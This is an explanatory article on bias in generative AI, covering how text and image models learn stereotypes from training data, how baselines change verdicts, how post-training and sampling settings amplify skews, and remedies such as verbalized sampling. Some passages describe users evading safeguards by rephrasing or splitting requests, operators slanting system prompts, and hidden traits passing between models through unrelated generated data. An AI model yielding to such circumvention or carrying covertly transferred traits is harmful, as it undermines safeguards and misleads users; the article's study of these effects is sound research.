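# Bias in Generative AI: How Models Learn It, How People Exploit It and What Reduces It

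## What counts as bias in a generative model?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video. ChatGPT writes text, for example, and Stable Diffusion draws pictures from written descriptions. Developers train these systems on very large collections of human writing and images, and the systems reproduce the patterns they learn, including stereotypes. A generative model is biased when it systematically depicts or treats groups of people differently, for instance by drawing nearly every programmer as a man. Researchers have found such differences by gender, race, disability, dialect and many other characteristics. Some people also use these systems to produce prejudiced material on purpose, which is a separate problem and has different remedies.

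### How developers make a model and how people use it

Each system is built around a model, a network of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength expressed as a number, and training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages.

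Pretraining comes first and takes longest. A text model receives a passage from its training text and predicts the words that come next. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's connections. After billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months of computing, the model can continue almost any text, and it does so the way people wrote the text it learned from. According to *Gendered by Design*, an explainer from GENDER.ED at the University of Edinburgh, typical training text more often describes doctors as men, usually depicts nurses as women, and mentions gender-diverse people far less.

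Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture in small steps until nothing of the picture remains, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, guided by the user's words. According to *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026), later methods cut the number of steps needed to make a picture from about a thousand to as few as 20.

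Both kinds of model could answer any request in many ways, and sampling is how they produce one of them. A text model draws each word at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities, while an image model generates a picture from random starting noise. The same request can therefore give different results each time.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a product. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then reward outputs that score well. For mathematics or computer code, a program can check the answer. For most other outputs, the score has to reflect what people like, and since people cannot grade millions of outputs, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about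 5 million human votes, each a choice between two pictures, with pictures from more than 100 image models. It gives each picture a single score for a given request, and further training pushes the image generator towards higher scores. The score is an imperfect measure of quality, because when Ban and colleagues trained an image model on preference scores alone, the scores kept rising while the pictures stopped improving and then got worse.

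A company that builds a product on a finished model usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system prompt that tells the model to provide healthy recipes, so that when a user asks what to cook, the model suggests healthy dishes. The model's developer and the company behind the application can each add a layer of instructions, and users normally see neither. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models information about a person's group, such as a religion or a disability, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six wrote more biased descriptions of the groups when the information was in the system prompt. Placing it there could also change how the models ranked people competing for a resource.

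### Representational and allocative harm

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define bias broadly in *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", where treatment includes representation as well as decisions. Much bias in this sense is harmless or even necessary. A program that sorts galaxies by shape has to treat some differently from others, and an employer who prefers qualified applicants is biased towards qualifications. ISO/IEC therefore uses the term "unwanted bias" for bias that the task doesn't require, and unfairness for the effect on people.

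Calling a difference a bias in the critical sense is a moral judgement as well as a measurement, and researchers have often skipped the judgement. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many never explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why. A usable claim of bias names the group, the difference and the harm.

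Researchers commonly sort the harms of bias into two kinds. One is representational harm, which comes from how a system depicts a group or from leaving the group out. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 language models write short stories and recorded which traits the models gave to which characters. Twelve of the 23 disproportionately linked Jewish characters with jobs in finance. Such a story repeats an old prejudice to whoever reads it, though nobody loses money because of it.

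Allocative harm occurs when a group loses out on a job, a loan or some other good. GENDER.ED gives the example of two loan applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender. If a model regularly recommends the man's and turns down the woman's, women miss out on loans they qualified for.

Some classifications add poorer quality of service as a third kind, as when a voice assistant fails to recognise people with speech impairments. Researchers also disagree about how the first two kinds connect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats allocative bias as a direct consequence of representational bias. A model that links leadership with men might well rank a woman's application lower, but Blodgett and colleagues found that researchers tended to assume the link without testing it. Of the 146 papers they reviewed, 30 gave allocative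 harm as a reason for the work, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. A stereotype in a model's stories is therefore weak evidence of bias in its loan decisions, but it can count as a harm even if it doesn't affect them.

### The choice of baseline

Whether a model shows too few women depends on what its pictures are compared with. In an invented example, an image model produces 100 pictures of a software developer, and 5 of them show women. That 5 per cent could be compared with the 15 per cent of captions for developer pictures in the training data that described women, the 20 per cent of developers' jobs that women hold, or an equal share of 50 per cent.

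| Baseline (invented figures) | Women expected in 100 pictures | Shortfall | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training captions | 15 | 10 | The model exaggerates the skew in its data |
| Workforce | 20 | 15 | The pictures misstate who does the job |
| Equal shares | 50 | 45 | Women get far less than equal visibility |

The model fails all three comparisons, but each failure is a different problem. The comparison with the captions shows that something in the model's training or sampling pushed it beyond its data, which researchers call bias amplification. The comparison with the workforce shows that its pictures are inaccurate, whether it exaggerated its data or copied them. Equal shares are an ideal about what pictures ought to show, so labour statistics cannot disprove it.

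The same output can count as biased under one standard but not another. Suppose the developer retrains the model and it now shows 15 women. That matches the captions in its training data, so the model isn't amplifying their imbalance, but it is still 5 women short of the workforce figure and 35 short of equal shares. If it showed 20 women, it would match the workforce and exceed the share in its training data, but would still be 30 short of equal shares.

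The example also shows why a comparison with the workforce cannot show where the shortfall arose. Of the original 15 points, 5 were already in the captions and the model added 10, but a tester who has only the pictures and the labour statistics cannot separate the two. Roos and colleagues make this objection to much of the published discussion of amplification. They point out that whether to look for a remedy in the training and sampling or in the collection depends on where the shortfall arose.

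The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to underrepresent a group or overrepresent it. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion and compared them with both equal shares and US workforce figures. Women were underrepresented among programmers on either baseline, since 97 to 100 per cent of the pictures showed men and women are 22 per cent of the workforce. Among pilots, the three older generations showed 12 to 20 per cent women, which is far below half but above the 9 per cent of American pilots who are women. Gupta and Brown call the difference from the workforce figure an "amplification gap". Roos and colleagues warn against this use of "amplification" because it involves no comparison with the training data.

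Comparisons with workforce figures still depend on how an occupation is defined. American statistics, for example, have no single category for "cleaner". Women are about 29 per cent of janitors and building cleaners and about 89 per cent of maids and housekeeping cleaners, and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46 per cent. The models drew women in 8 to 20 per cent of the pictures. Women are therefore underrepresented under either definition, but by 9 to 21 percentage points if "cleaner" means a janitor and by 69 to 81 points if it means a housekeeper.

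Workforce baselines also differ between countries. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five image models with German employment statistics and found that all but one showed less male dominance in technical jobs than the German workforce has. Earlier studies that used American figures had found models more skewed than the workforce. The change of baseline may explain part of the contrast, but the studies also covered different models, and *BAFIS* could only roughly match its 151 occupations to broad German job categories. Still, a developer could cite the German comparison as evidence of fairness while a critic cited a departure from equal shares of men and women as evidence of bias, and both would have accurate figures. More data would not settle their disagreement, because they are applying conflicting standards of fairness.

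### Why one output cannot show a skew

A single picture of a male developer doesn't show that a model is biased, because a model that drew men and women equally often would still draw a man half the time. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instance harm from distributional harm. A slur is an instance harm because it is harmful in the one output that contains it. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless on its own, and becomes part of a distributional harm only if the model makes doctors male far more often than any other gender. Detecting that pattern requires collecting many sentences.

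Measuring bias reliably takes far more than ten outputs. Suppose the invented model's true rate is 5 women in 100 pictures. A user who asks for ten pictures will get ten men about 60 per cent of the time. But a model that matched the workforce, at 20 per cent women, would also produce ten men about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times), so ten men are only weak evidence of bias. A hundred pictures give much stronger evidence, because a model that matched its captions, at 15 per cent women, would produce five women or fewer less than twice in a thousand attempts. With a thousand pictures, a measured rate of 5 per cent has a margin of error of only about 1.4 percentage points either way.

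Gupta and Brown had 100 pictures for each pairing of an occupation with a model, which gave margins of error of up to 9.8 points. In 16 of the 80 pairings, the result was too close to an even split for them to call it a skew. Each model had 2,000 pictures in total, which reduced the margin for the model as a whole to about 1.8 points. More pictures reduce chance error but not errors in labelling. Gupta and Brown used software to classify the apparent gender of each face, and when one of them checked 50 pictures by hand, the results matched the software's on 48.

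Ordinary users are unlikely to notice this kind of bias, because each sees only a handful of unobjectionable outputs and the pattern appears only across thousands of people's requests. One story about a Jewish banker, for example, does not show that a model links Jewish people with banking. Many tests have missed such patterns for the same reason. Le Jeune and colleagues observe that most earlier studies of free writing scored outputs one at a time and looked for openly harmful text, which current models rarely produce. Le Jeune's team instead collected about 650,000 stories and kept an association only if it passed a statistical test and the trait appeared at least twice as often with the group as it did overall.

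### Unintended bias and deliberate biased content

A system can be biased even if nobody intended it to be. ISO/IEC describes software that reviews job applications and favours years of continuous service. This puts people who took time off to care for relatives at a disadvantage, although the rule mentions neither carers nor women and its designers may have thought only of experience. Such a bias can also spread because many products rely on a few models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that biases in widely adopted systems could cause failures in several industries at once.

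Deliberate biased content is material that someone makes to denigrate a group or push a slanted account. A user might ask a model for fifty demeaning cartoons of immigrants, or a few hundred social media posts that blame one religion for a crime. The model may be working exactly as the user intends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malfunctions and malicious use as separate categories of risk, and the same distinction separates bias that a model learns from biased content that people use it to make.

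Bias that a model has learned and bias that a user asks for need different remedies because the prejudice enters at different points. When a neutral request for "a software developer" returns pictures of 95 men, the bias comes from the system. The model's developer can measure it and try to correct it through the data, the training or the instructions, and the user has no reason to resist. When somebody orders demeaning cartoons, the prejudice is in the request. A model that draws every profession in perfect proportion could still draw those cartoons, so the remedies are to refuse the request, watch for accounts that produce such material in bulk, and trace or label the images that get out. These measures would not add women to the pictures of software developers, because a filter for hateful requests would not flag a request for "a software developer".

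Some users also deliberately try to get around safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. They can also use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Safeguards on these models are easier to remove, nobody can recall a model after its release, and people can run it where no company monitors its use.

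Someone other than the user may intend the bias. An operator can write a system prompt that slants every answer about some group, so that a user who asks an ordinary question receives biased content. To an outsider, this looks the same as a fault in the training. Neumann and colleagues stress that often no single party sees all the instructions a model has received, so to tell whether a bias was intended, an investigator needs those instructions and the training records as well as the outputs.

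## How does a model pick up prejudice from its training data?

A text model learns stereotypes the same way it learns grammar and facts, by predicting the next word. The training procedure penalizes the model more when it gave a lower probability to the word that actually came next. The penalty is the same whether that word reflects a fact about the world or the writer's prejudice.

### From word counts to stereotypes

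Suppose that in an invented collection of text, sentences that begin "The nurse said that" continue with "she" 80 per cent of the time and with "he" 20 per cent. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the remaining 1 − q, its average penalty is:

−0.8 log₂(q) − 0.2 log₂(1 − q)

A model that treats the two pronouns equally (q = 0.5) has an average penalty of 1. The penalty is lowest, at 0.72, when q is 0.8, and rises to 0.92 when q is 0.95. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text. Exaggerating those proportions also raises the penalty, so exaggeration must partly have other causes, such as later training on human preferences.

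Researchers measure how strongly two words go together with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of sentences that contain the word x, p(y) is the share that contain y, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. If the words occurred independently, p(x, y) would equal p(x) multiplied by p(y), and the PMI would be zero. The PMI is positive if the words appear together more often than they would independently, and negative if they appear together less often.

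Take 10,000 invented sentences, of which 100 contain "nurse", 2,000 contain "she" and 3,000 contain "he".

| Pair | Sentences expected by chance | Sentences found | Ratio | PMI (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 20 | 60 | 3 | 1.58 |
| nurse, he | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | −1.00 |

"Nurse" appears with "she" four times as often as with "he". Because "he" is more common overall, the association of "nurse" with "she" is stronger than the raw counts indicate. The two PMI values differ by 2.58, which corresponds to a sixfold difference.

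Counts like these show that a pattern exists in the text, but they can't show that it makes a model biased. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the text and repeating part of the training. The researchers used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers have published the training data and many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Each test sentence mentioned two professions and a pronoun, and the model had to work out which person the pronoun meant. The researchers identified the professions for which a model succeeded only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. In the training documents that mentioned those professions, they then swapped the stereotypical pronouns for the opposite ones.

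The gap in accuracy narrowed after a short stretch of retraining on the altered documents, in both models and for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions. Word co-occurrence is therefore a cause of the bias, though probably not the only one. In a parallel experiment on factual knowledge, Nadkarni and colleagues took a stretch of training data and removed every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models learned fewer of the facts, but still did far better than a simple guessing rule.

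A model also generalises from the patterns it finds. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation models, which have to choose a gender for many terms. Their training data clearly skewed masculine, but none of the models closely followed how often each term was masculine or feminine in that data. The paper concluded that the models had absorbed a broader bias. Correcting the counts for a list of known words might therefore leave much of the problem in place.

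### When the bias appears

Most research on bias measures finished models, but *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, 2026) follows bias through training. It covers more than 780 checkpoints from several families of open models. Its two main tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, consist of paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and the same sentence with "diligent" instead. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A score of 50 means no overall preference. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs on subjects including race, religion, age and disability, and StereoSet has 2,106 examples on race, profession, gender and religion.

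In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, most of the bias appeared very early in pretraining. Its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1 before training to 58.1 after the first 130,000 of 1.9 million steps, and the rest of pretraining added only 1.6 points. The model's command of language improved over the same period, and across 40 checkpoints its CrowS-Pairs score had a correlation of 0.90 with its performance on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are frequent word patterns like any others, so a model picks them up as it learns to write fluently.

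To check this explanation, they calculated PMI from samples of the models' training text, counting two words as together if they occurred within 40 words of each other. For each pair of sentences, they measured how much more strongly the text linked the group with the stereotyped word than with the alternative, as in the nurse example. They then compared this difference with the model's preference, allowing for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no positive relationship between the two. From step 2,000 onwards, models tended to favour the stereotype more where the text had the stronger association. This held on both tests, and in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, an older family of open models. The result is only a correlation, but it agrees with the pronoun-swapping experiment.

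The random seed, which determines a model's starting values and the order of its training text, made little difference to the overall score. Ten Pythia models that differed only in their seeds scored within 3.9 points of one another on CrowS-Pairs. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs. The seed that came closest to 50 on one test was not the closest on the other, so developers cannot rely on picking a good seed.

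Changing the data had a larger effect, though it did not remove the bias. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same design, each trained on a different mix of text. Every model leaned towards the stereotype, scoring between 52.0 and 59.8 on CrowS-Pairs and between 59.4 and 63.7 on StereoSet, where 50 is neutral. Leaving out Reddit text brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions.

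### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training barely changed the overall score. OLMo 2 1B scored 59.7 on CrowS-Pairs both at the end of pretraining and as a finished chat model. Since the model could have changed internally while its score stayed similar, Yahia and colleagues also used activation patching, a method for finding which internal signals cause a behaviour.

A model represents each word as lists of numbers, called activations, which change from one layer of the network to the next. The researchers first ran each sentence pair normally and recorded the activations. Next they added random noise to the word for the group, which weakened the preference for the stereotype. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one original activation at a time, and measured how much of the lost preference returned. In three families of models, restoring the group word's activation at the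 first layer recovered 58 to 82 per cent of the lost preference.

The researchers then swapped activations between the pretrained and post-trained versions of each model. At the first layer, a swapped activation restored almost the same share of the preference as the model's own, with a difference of at most 2.4 percentage points. Post-training had therefore left the internal representation of these stereotypes largely intact, but it made stereotypes about professions 14 per cent stronger in OLMo 2 and 10 per cent stronger in Qwen2.5. Llama 3.2 showed no clear change.

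All of these models are small, with no more than 13 billion parameters, and the patching experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion. The main tests also compare the probabilities of ready-made sentences, which doesn't show what a chat model would write in reply to a user. Yahia and colleagues tried a multiple-choice test as well, but the smaller models favoured particular answer letters, which made the results unreliable. The wording of the sentences affects the scores too. Before it had learned anything, OLMo 2 1B favoured the stereotype in only 21 per cent of the religion pairs. Changes in a score during training are therefore more informative than its distance from 50 per cent.

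The San Diego team found that ordinary post-training left the stereotypes in place in these models, and they conclude that effective correction has to take place during pretraining. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because post-training designed to remove the stereotypes might do better.

Research on cognitive biases supports the same conclusion. These are systematic errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models separately on each of two collections of instructions and answers, then measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their instruction data, and the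 same pattern appeared in a second pair of models.

However, the grouping was loose. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, sorting by pretrained model scored 0.10 and sorting by instruction data scored 0.03. The two main models also differed in design as well as in pretraining text, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the text was responsible. Post-training also affected some biases. One of the models, T5, had almost no tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion was believable, but instruction training gave it a strong one. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a latent bias, which later training can bring out or modify.

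### Copying a distorted picture of the world

If a model learns from accurate text that most programmers are men, it has copied a real inequality. Training data can also be wrong about the world. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025) describes a stereotype that is common online but has little basis in the workforce. The researchers examined almost 1.4 million pictures and videos from five websites, including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and women consistently appeared younger than men. The US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year studied, yet men appeared older in Google's images.

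A collection of genuine photographs can still be distorted by which people it includes. The researchers checked the real ages of celebrities pictured on IMDb, a film database, and found that the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men.

The same association between men and old age exists in text. Guilbeault and colleagues found it in nine language models trained on internet text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the more strongly a social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles.

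In June 2024, researchers had ChatGPT, using the model GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most of the requests included a name, and they matched the male and female names for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. ChatGPT then scored the résumés. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women, but young women scored higher than young men.

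The résumés show that ChatGPT, a widely used model, reproduces a distortion that is common online, but they cannot show which training data the bias came from. Only an outside baseline such as the census can reveal this kind of error. The census comparison is fairly coarse, because the researchers could find figures for age and gender together only for whole industries, not single occupations.

### Who is in the data and what filters remove

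People who write online are not representative of the population. Guilbeault and colleagues note that Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male, and developers often train models on text from both sites. When a group writes little online but appears in other people's writing, a model learns about it mostly from outsiders. The problem is worse when the group is rarely mentioned, because a single event can then account for much of the text about it. For example, if a training set mentioned a small community in only 20 sentences, and 5 of them came from reports of one crime, a quarter of the text about that community would concern crime.

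Developers also discard much of the text they collect. A typical quality filter scores each document by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good, and they keep the highest-scoring documents. Such a filter can remove more of one group's writing than another's even if it doesn't refer to either group. For example, if the developers use textbooks and encyclopaedia articles as their standard, informal writing and writing in dialect may score poorly, and the filter would then remove much of the text by people who write that way.

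The effect of filters on stereotypes is hard to predict. In one of the San Diego comparisons, keeping only the top-scoring 10 per cent of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. A stricter filter, which selected educational text from the second collection, lowered the score from 59.2 to 52.0, the lowest of the 25 recipes. The same filter lowered the StereoSet score by only about 2 points. Neither test measures whose writing a filter has removed. A filter could improve a score by removing most of the text that mentions a group, which would leave the model with less information about that group.

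### Learning from another model's text

Developers now train many models, called students, partly on text written by other models, called teachers. A student can pick up its teacher's biases just as it would those of human authors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, points out that teachers tend to repeat the most common patterns in their own training data and leave out rarer perspectives. A student may therefore learn an exaggerated version of its teacher's biases, and repeating the process can exaggerate them further.

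In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one of Meta's Llama models on a mixture of real biographies and biographies the model had written. The model-written share ranged from none to half. They tested how well the model could identify people's professions from other biographies. Adding the model-written text made it more accurate for men and less accurate for women.

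In most versions of the experiment, though, the researchers had told the model to write biased text. Those versions show that a model can inherit bias from generated text, but not how much it normally would. One version used neutral instructions with no gender cues, and it produced the largest disparities when the model later recommended people for jobs. Li and colleagues think this happened because nobody had balanced the numbers of men and women in the generated biographies.

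Filtering out openly biased text may not stop all bias from passing from one model to another. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model could pick up a trait from a teacher model's output even when that output had nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

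The effect was fragile. Before training, one student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers if its system prompt was the same as during training, about 20 per cent with a different system prompt and about 13 per cent with none. The transfer also depended on LoRA, a training method that needs less computing power because it leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. When Nief and colleagues retrained all the parameters, the transfer disappeared. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not publish details of how it trains customers' versions, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same explanation applies. These experiments transferred a preference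 for animals, and prejudice against a group of people might not transfer the same way.

A model can also pick up a bias from ordinary text after a filter has removed every explicit reference to it. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) looked for traces of such biases. Their method compares the meaning of a dataset's answers with that of answers from a clean source, then checks which topic the difference points to. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when they knew which model had written the data, and 0.46 when they did not. A developer who buys or downloads a dataset may well not know which model wrote it.

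### Repeating a slant in the prompt

A biased answer can also come from the text a model has just received. The model predicts each word of its answer from everything that comes before it, including the user's question, the system prompt and any web pages a search tool has added.

Sometimes a prompt merely triggers an association the model learned in training. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine models with sentences in which a gendered concept appeared near a person. An invented example is someone walking past a ballet school. The models had to state the person's likely gender. When the scene contained a concept associated with women, 34.8 per cent of the answers were female, compared with 14.2 per cent for a control sentence. Across all the concepts, placing the concept near the person shifted the answers 73 per cent as much as connecting it directly with the person.

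The wording of a question can steer an answer in a similar way. In one test, Itzhak and colleagues asked a model how much of a resource to allocate. In another version, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. A model with this bias gives a higher figure in the second version, although the extra question contains no information about the right amount.

A search tool could introduce a slant in the same way. Suppose a user asks about immigration and crime, and the tool returns five articles by campaigners on one side. A faithful summary of those articles would be one-sided even if the model had learned no bias on the subject. An investigator can test for this by repeating the question several times without the articles, or with a more balanced selection. If the slant disappears, the choice of articles caused it, and retraining the model would not fix it.

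## When does a model exaggerate the bias it was trained on?

To measure bias amplification, researchers subtract the skew in the training data from the skew in the model's output. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used this formula for pictures of people at work:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures of an occupation, and T is the percentage in the training pictures. If women appear in 25 per cent of the training pictures of engineers and 10 per cent of the generated ones, the skew grows from 25 points to 40, so A is 15. A negative value means the model reduced the skew.

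### Which training pictures to compare

Seshadri's team asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for pictures of 62 occupations, using short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the results with training pictures whose captions mentioned the same occupation. On average, the model appeared to amplify the skew by 12.57 points.

However, people write captions differently from prompts. Almost 60 per cent of the captions stated the person's gender, and this was more common when that gender was unusual for the job. Among the training pictures of mechanics, the caption stated the gender for 68 per cent of the women but only 30 per cent of the men. A prompt that says only "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions without gender words, which mostly accompany pictures of men. Among engineers, women made up 40 per cent of the pictures whose captions stated a gender and 10 per cent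 of the rest. The model's own pictures of engineers also showed 10 per cent women, the same share as in the training pictures whose captions most resembled the prompt.

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions without gender words, worded most like the prompt | 4.35 |

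About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared with the closest match. The remaining amplification depended on the prompt. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" an occupation and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" one. The researchers found very little amplification when they used training captions as prompts.

This explanation suggests that much of the problem lies in the mismatch between captions and requests, which a developer could work on without changing the model's design. Even so, someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten, although a quarter of the engineers in the training pictures were women.

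### How sampling settings change the skew

The remaining amplification could come from the way a program produces pictures from a trained model. Roos and colleagues tested this by keeping each model fixed and changing only its sampling settings. One of these is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the user's request shapes the picture. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the request and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference:

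guided estimate = estimate with request + w × (estimate with request − estimate without request)

Here w is the guidance scale. A higher value pushes the picture towards whatever distinguishes, say, pictures of surgeons from pictures in general. This usually makes pictures better but less varied.

If most surgeons in the training data are men, guidance exaggerates that majority along with other features of surgeon pictures. Suppose men appear in 80 per cent of the surgeon pictures and 50 per cent of all pictures. Men are then 1.6 times as common in surgeon pictures as in the whole set, and women 0.4 times as common. If guidance multiplied the original shares by these ratios once at w = 1, the weights would be 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 for men and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for women, so 94 per cent of the generated pictures would show men. Multiplying by the ratios twice, at w = 2, would raise that to 98 per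 cent. This arithmetic only roughly describes real samplers.

To measure the effect, Roos's team trained small models on data with a known bias, such as handwritten digits that usually appeared on a particular background colour. The same model could reduce or amplify the bias. With low guidance and few steps, it produced the usual pairing less often than that pairing appeared in the training data, and with high guidance, more often.

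Taking more steps also increased the bias. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of pictures showing men rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent as the number of steps increased, so the share showing women fell from about 5 in 100 to about 1 in 100. Picture quality soon levelled off, but the skew kept growing. The researchers suspect that taking only a few steps causes small numerical errors, which lead to rarer kinds of picture.

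These lawyer pictures cannot show whether the model amplified the bias in its training data, because the team had no reliable figure for lawyers in that data. They do show that measured bias depends on the model's settings as well as the model itself, so an audit that leaves out the settings is hard to compare with others. Changing the settings reduced the bias in these experiments but never removed it.

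### Why rewards for familiar answers sharpen a skew

In text models, training on human preferences can also exaggerate a skew. Besides rewarding high scores, developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its original version. Let p_ref(y) be the original probability of an answer y, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best solution to this training problem is:

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

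The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Rescaling these values so that they add up to 1 produces the final probabilities. A smaller β gives the rewards more influence.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as the answer's real quality, q(y), plus a bonus of α log p_ref(y) for being typical. Putting this into the formula gives:

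p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ · exp(q(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters favour typical answers at all, α is positive and γ is above 1. When two answers are equally good, their new relative probabilities depend only on their original probabilities and the power γ. Suppose a model originally makes the nurse in a story a woman 60 per cent of the time and a man 40 per cent, and the stories are equally good. At γ = 2, the share of women becomes 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69 per cent.

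| γ | Stories with a woman | Stories with a man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% |

Sharpening makes the more common answer even more common, but it never changes which answer that is. This may help explain why post-training barely changed the overall bias score in the San Diego checkpoint study, since that score depends only on which of two sentences is more probable.

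*Verbalized Sampling* finds evidence of typicality bias in a public collection of rated answers. It uses 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, meaning the one to which a pretrained model gave a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

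There is good evidence that α is positive, but it isn't enough to work out how large γ is in a commercial model, because γ also depends on β and on the scale of the rewards. Typical answers may also be better in ways that a correctness rating doesn't measure, such as being easier to read.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes a strong default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. When asked for a love story about a nurse, the model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the story began with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes continued it so that the nurse was a woman. The example doesn't include the pretrained version for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training created this default.

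### Asking for several answers

Zhang's team also proposes a remedy that requires no retraining, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In their example, the ordinary request produced the same joke about a mugging five times, while the new one produced five different jokes. They reason that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list.

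In creative writing, verbalized sampling made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. It recovered about two-thirds of the variety the model had before post-training. The gain may not come from the stated probabilities, however. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers to a question, or worse. With a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8 per cent of the possible answers when asked for them all and 87.2 per cent with verbalized sampling.

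More variety doesn't guarantee less bias. Five different stories about a nurse could all be about women, so a test of the remedy would have to count the characters by gender as well as measure how much the stories differ.

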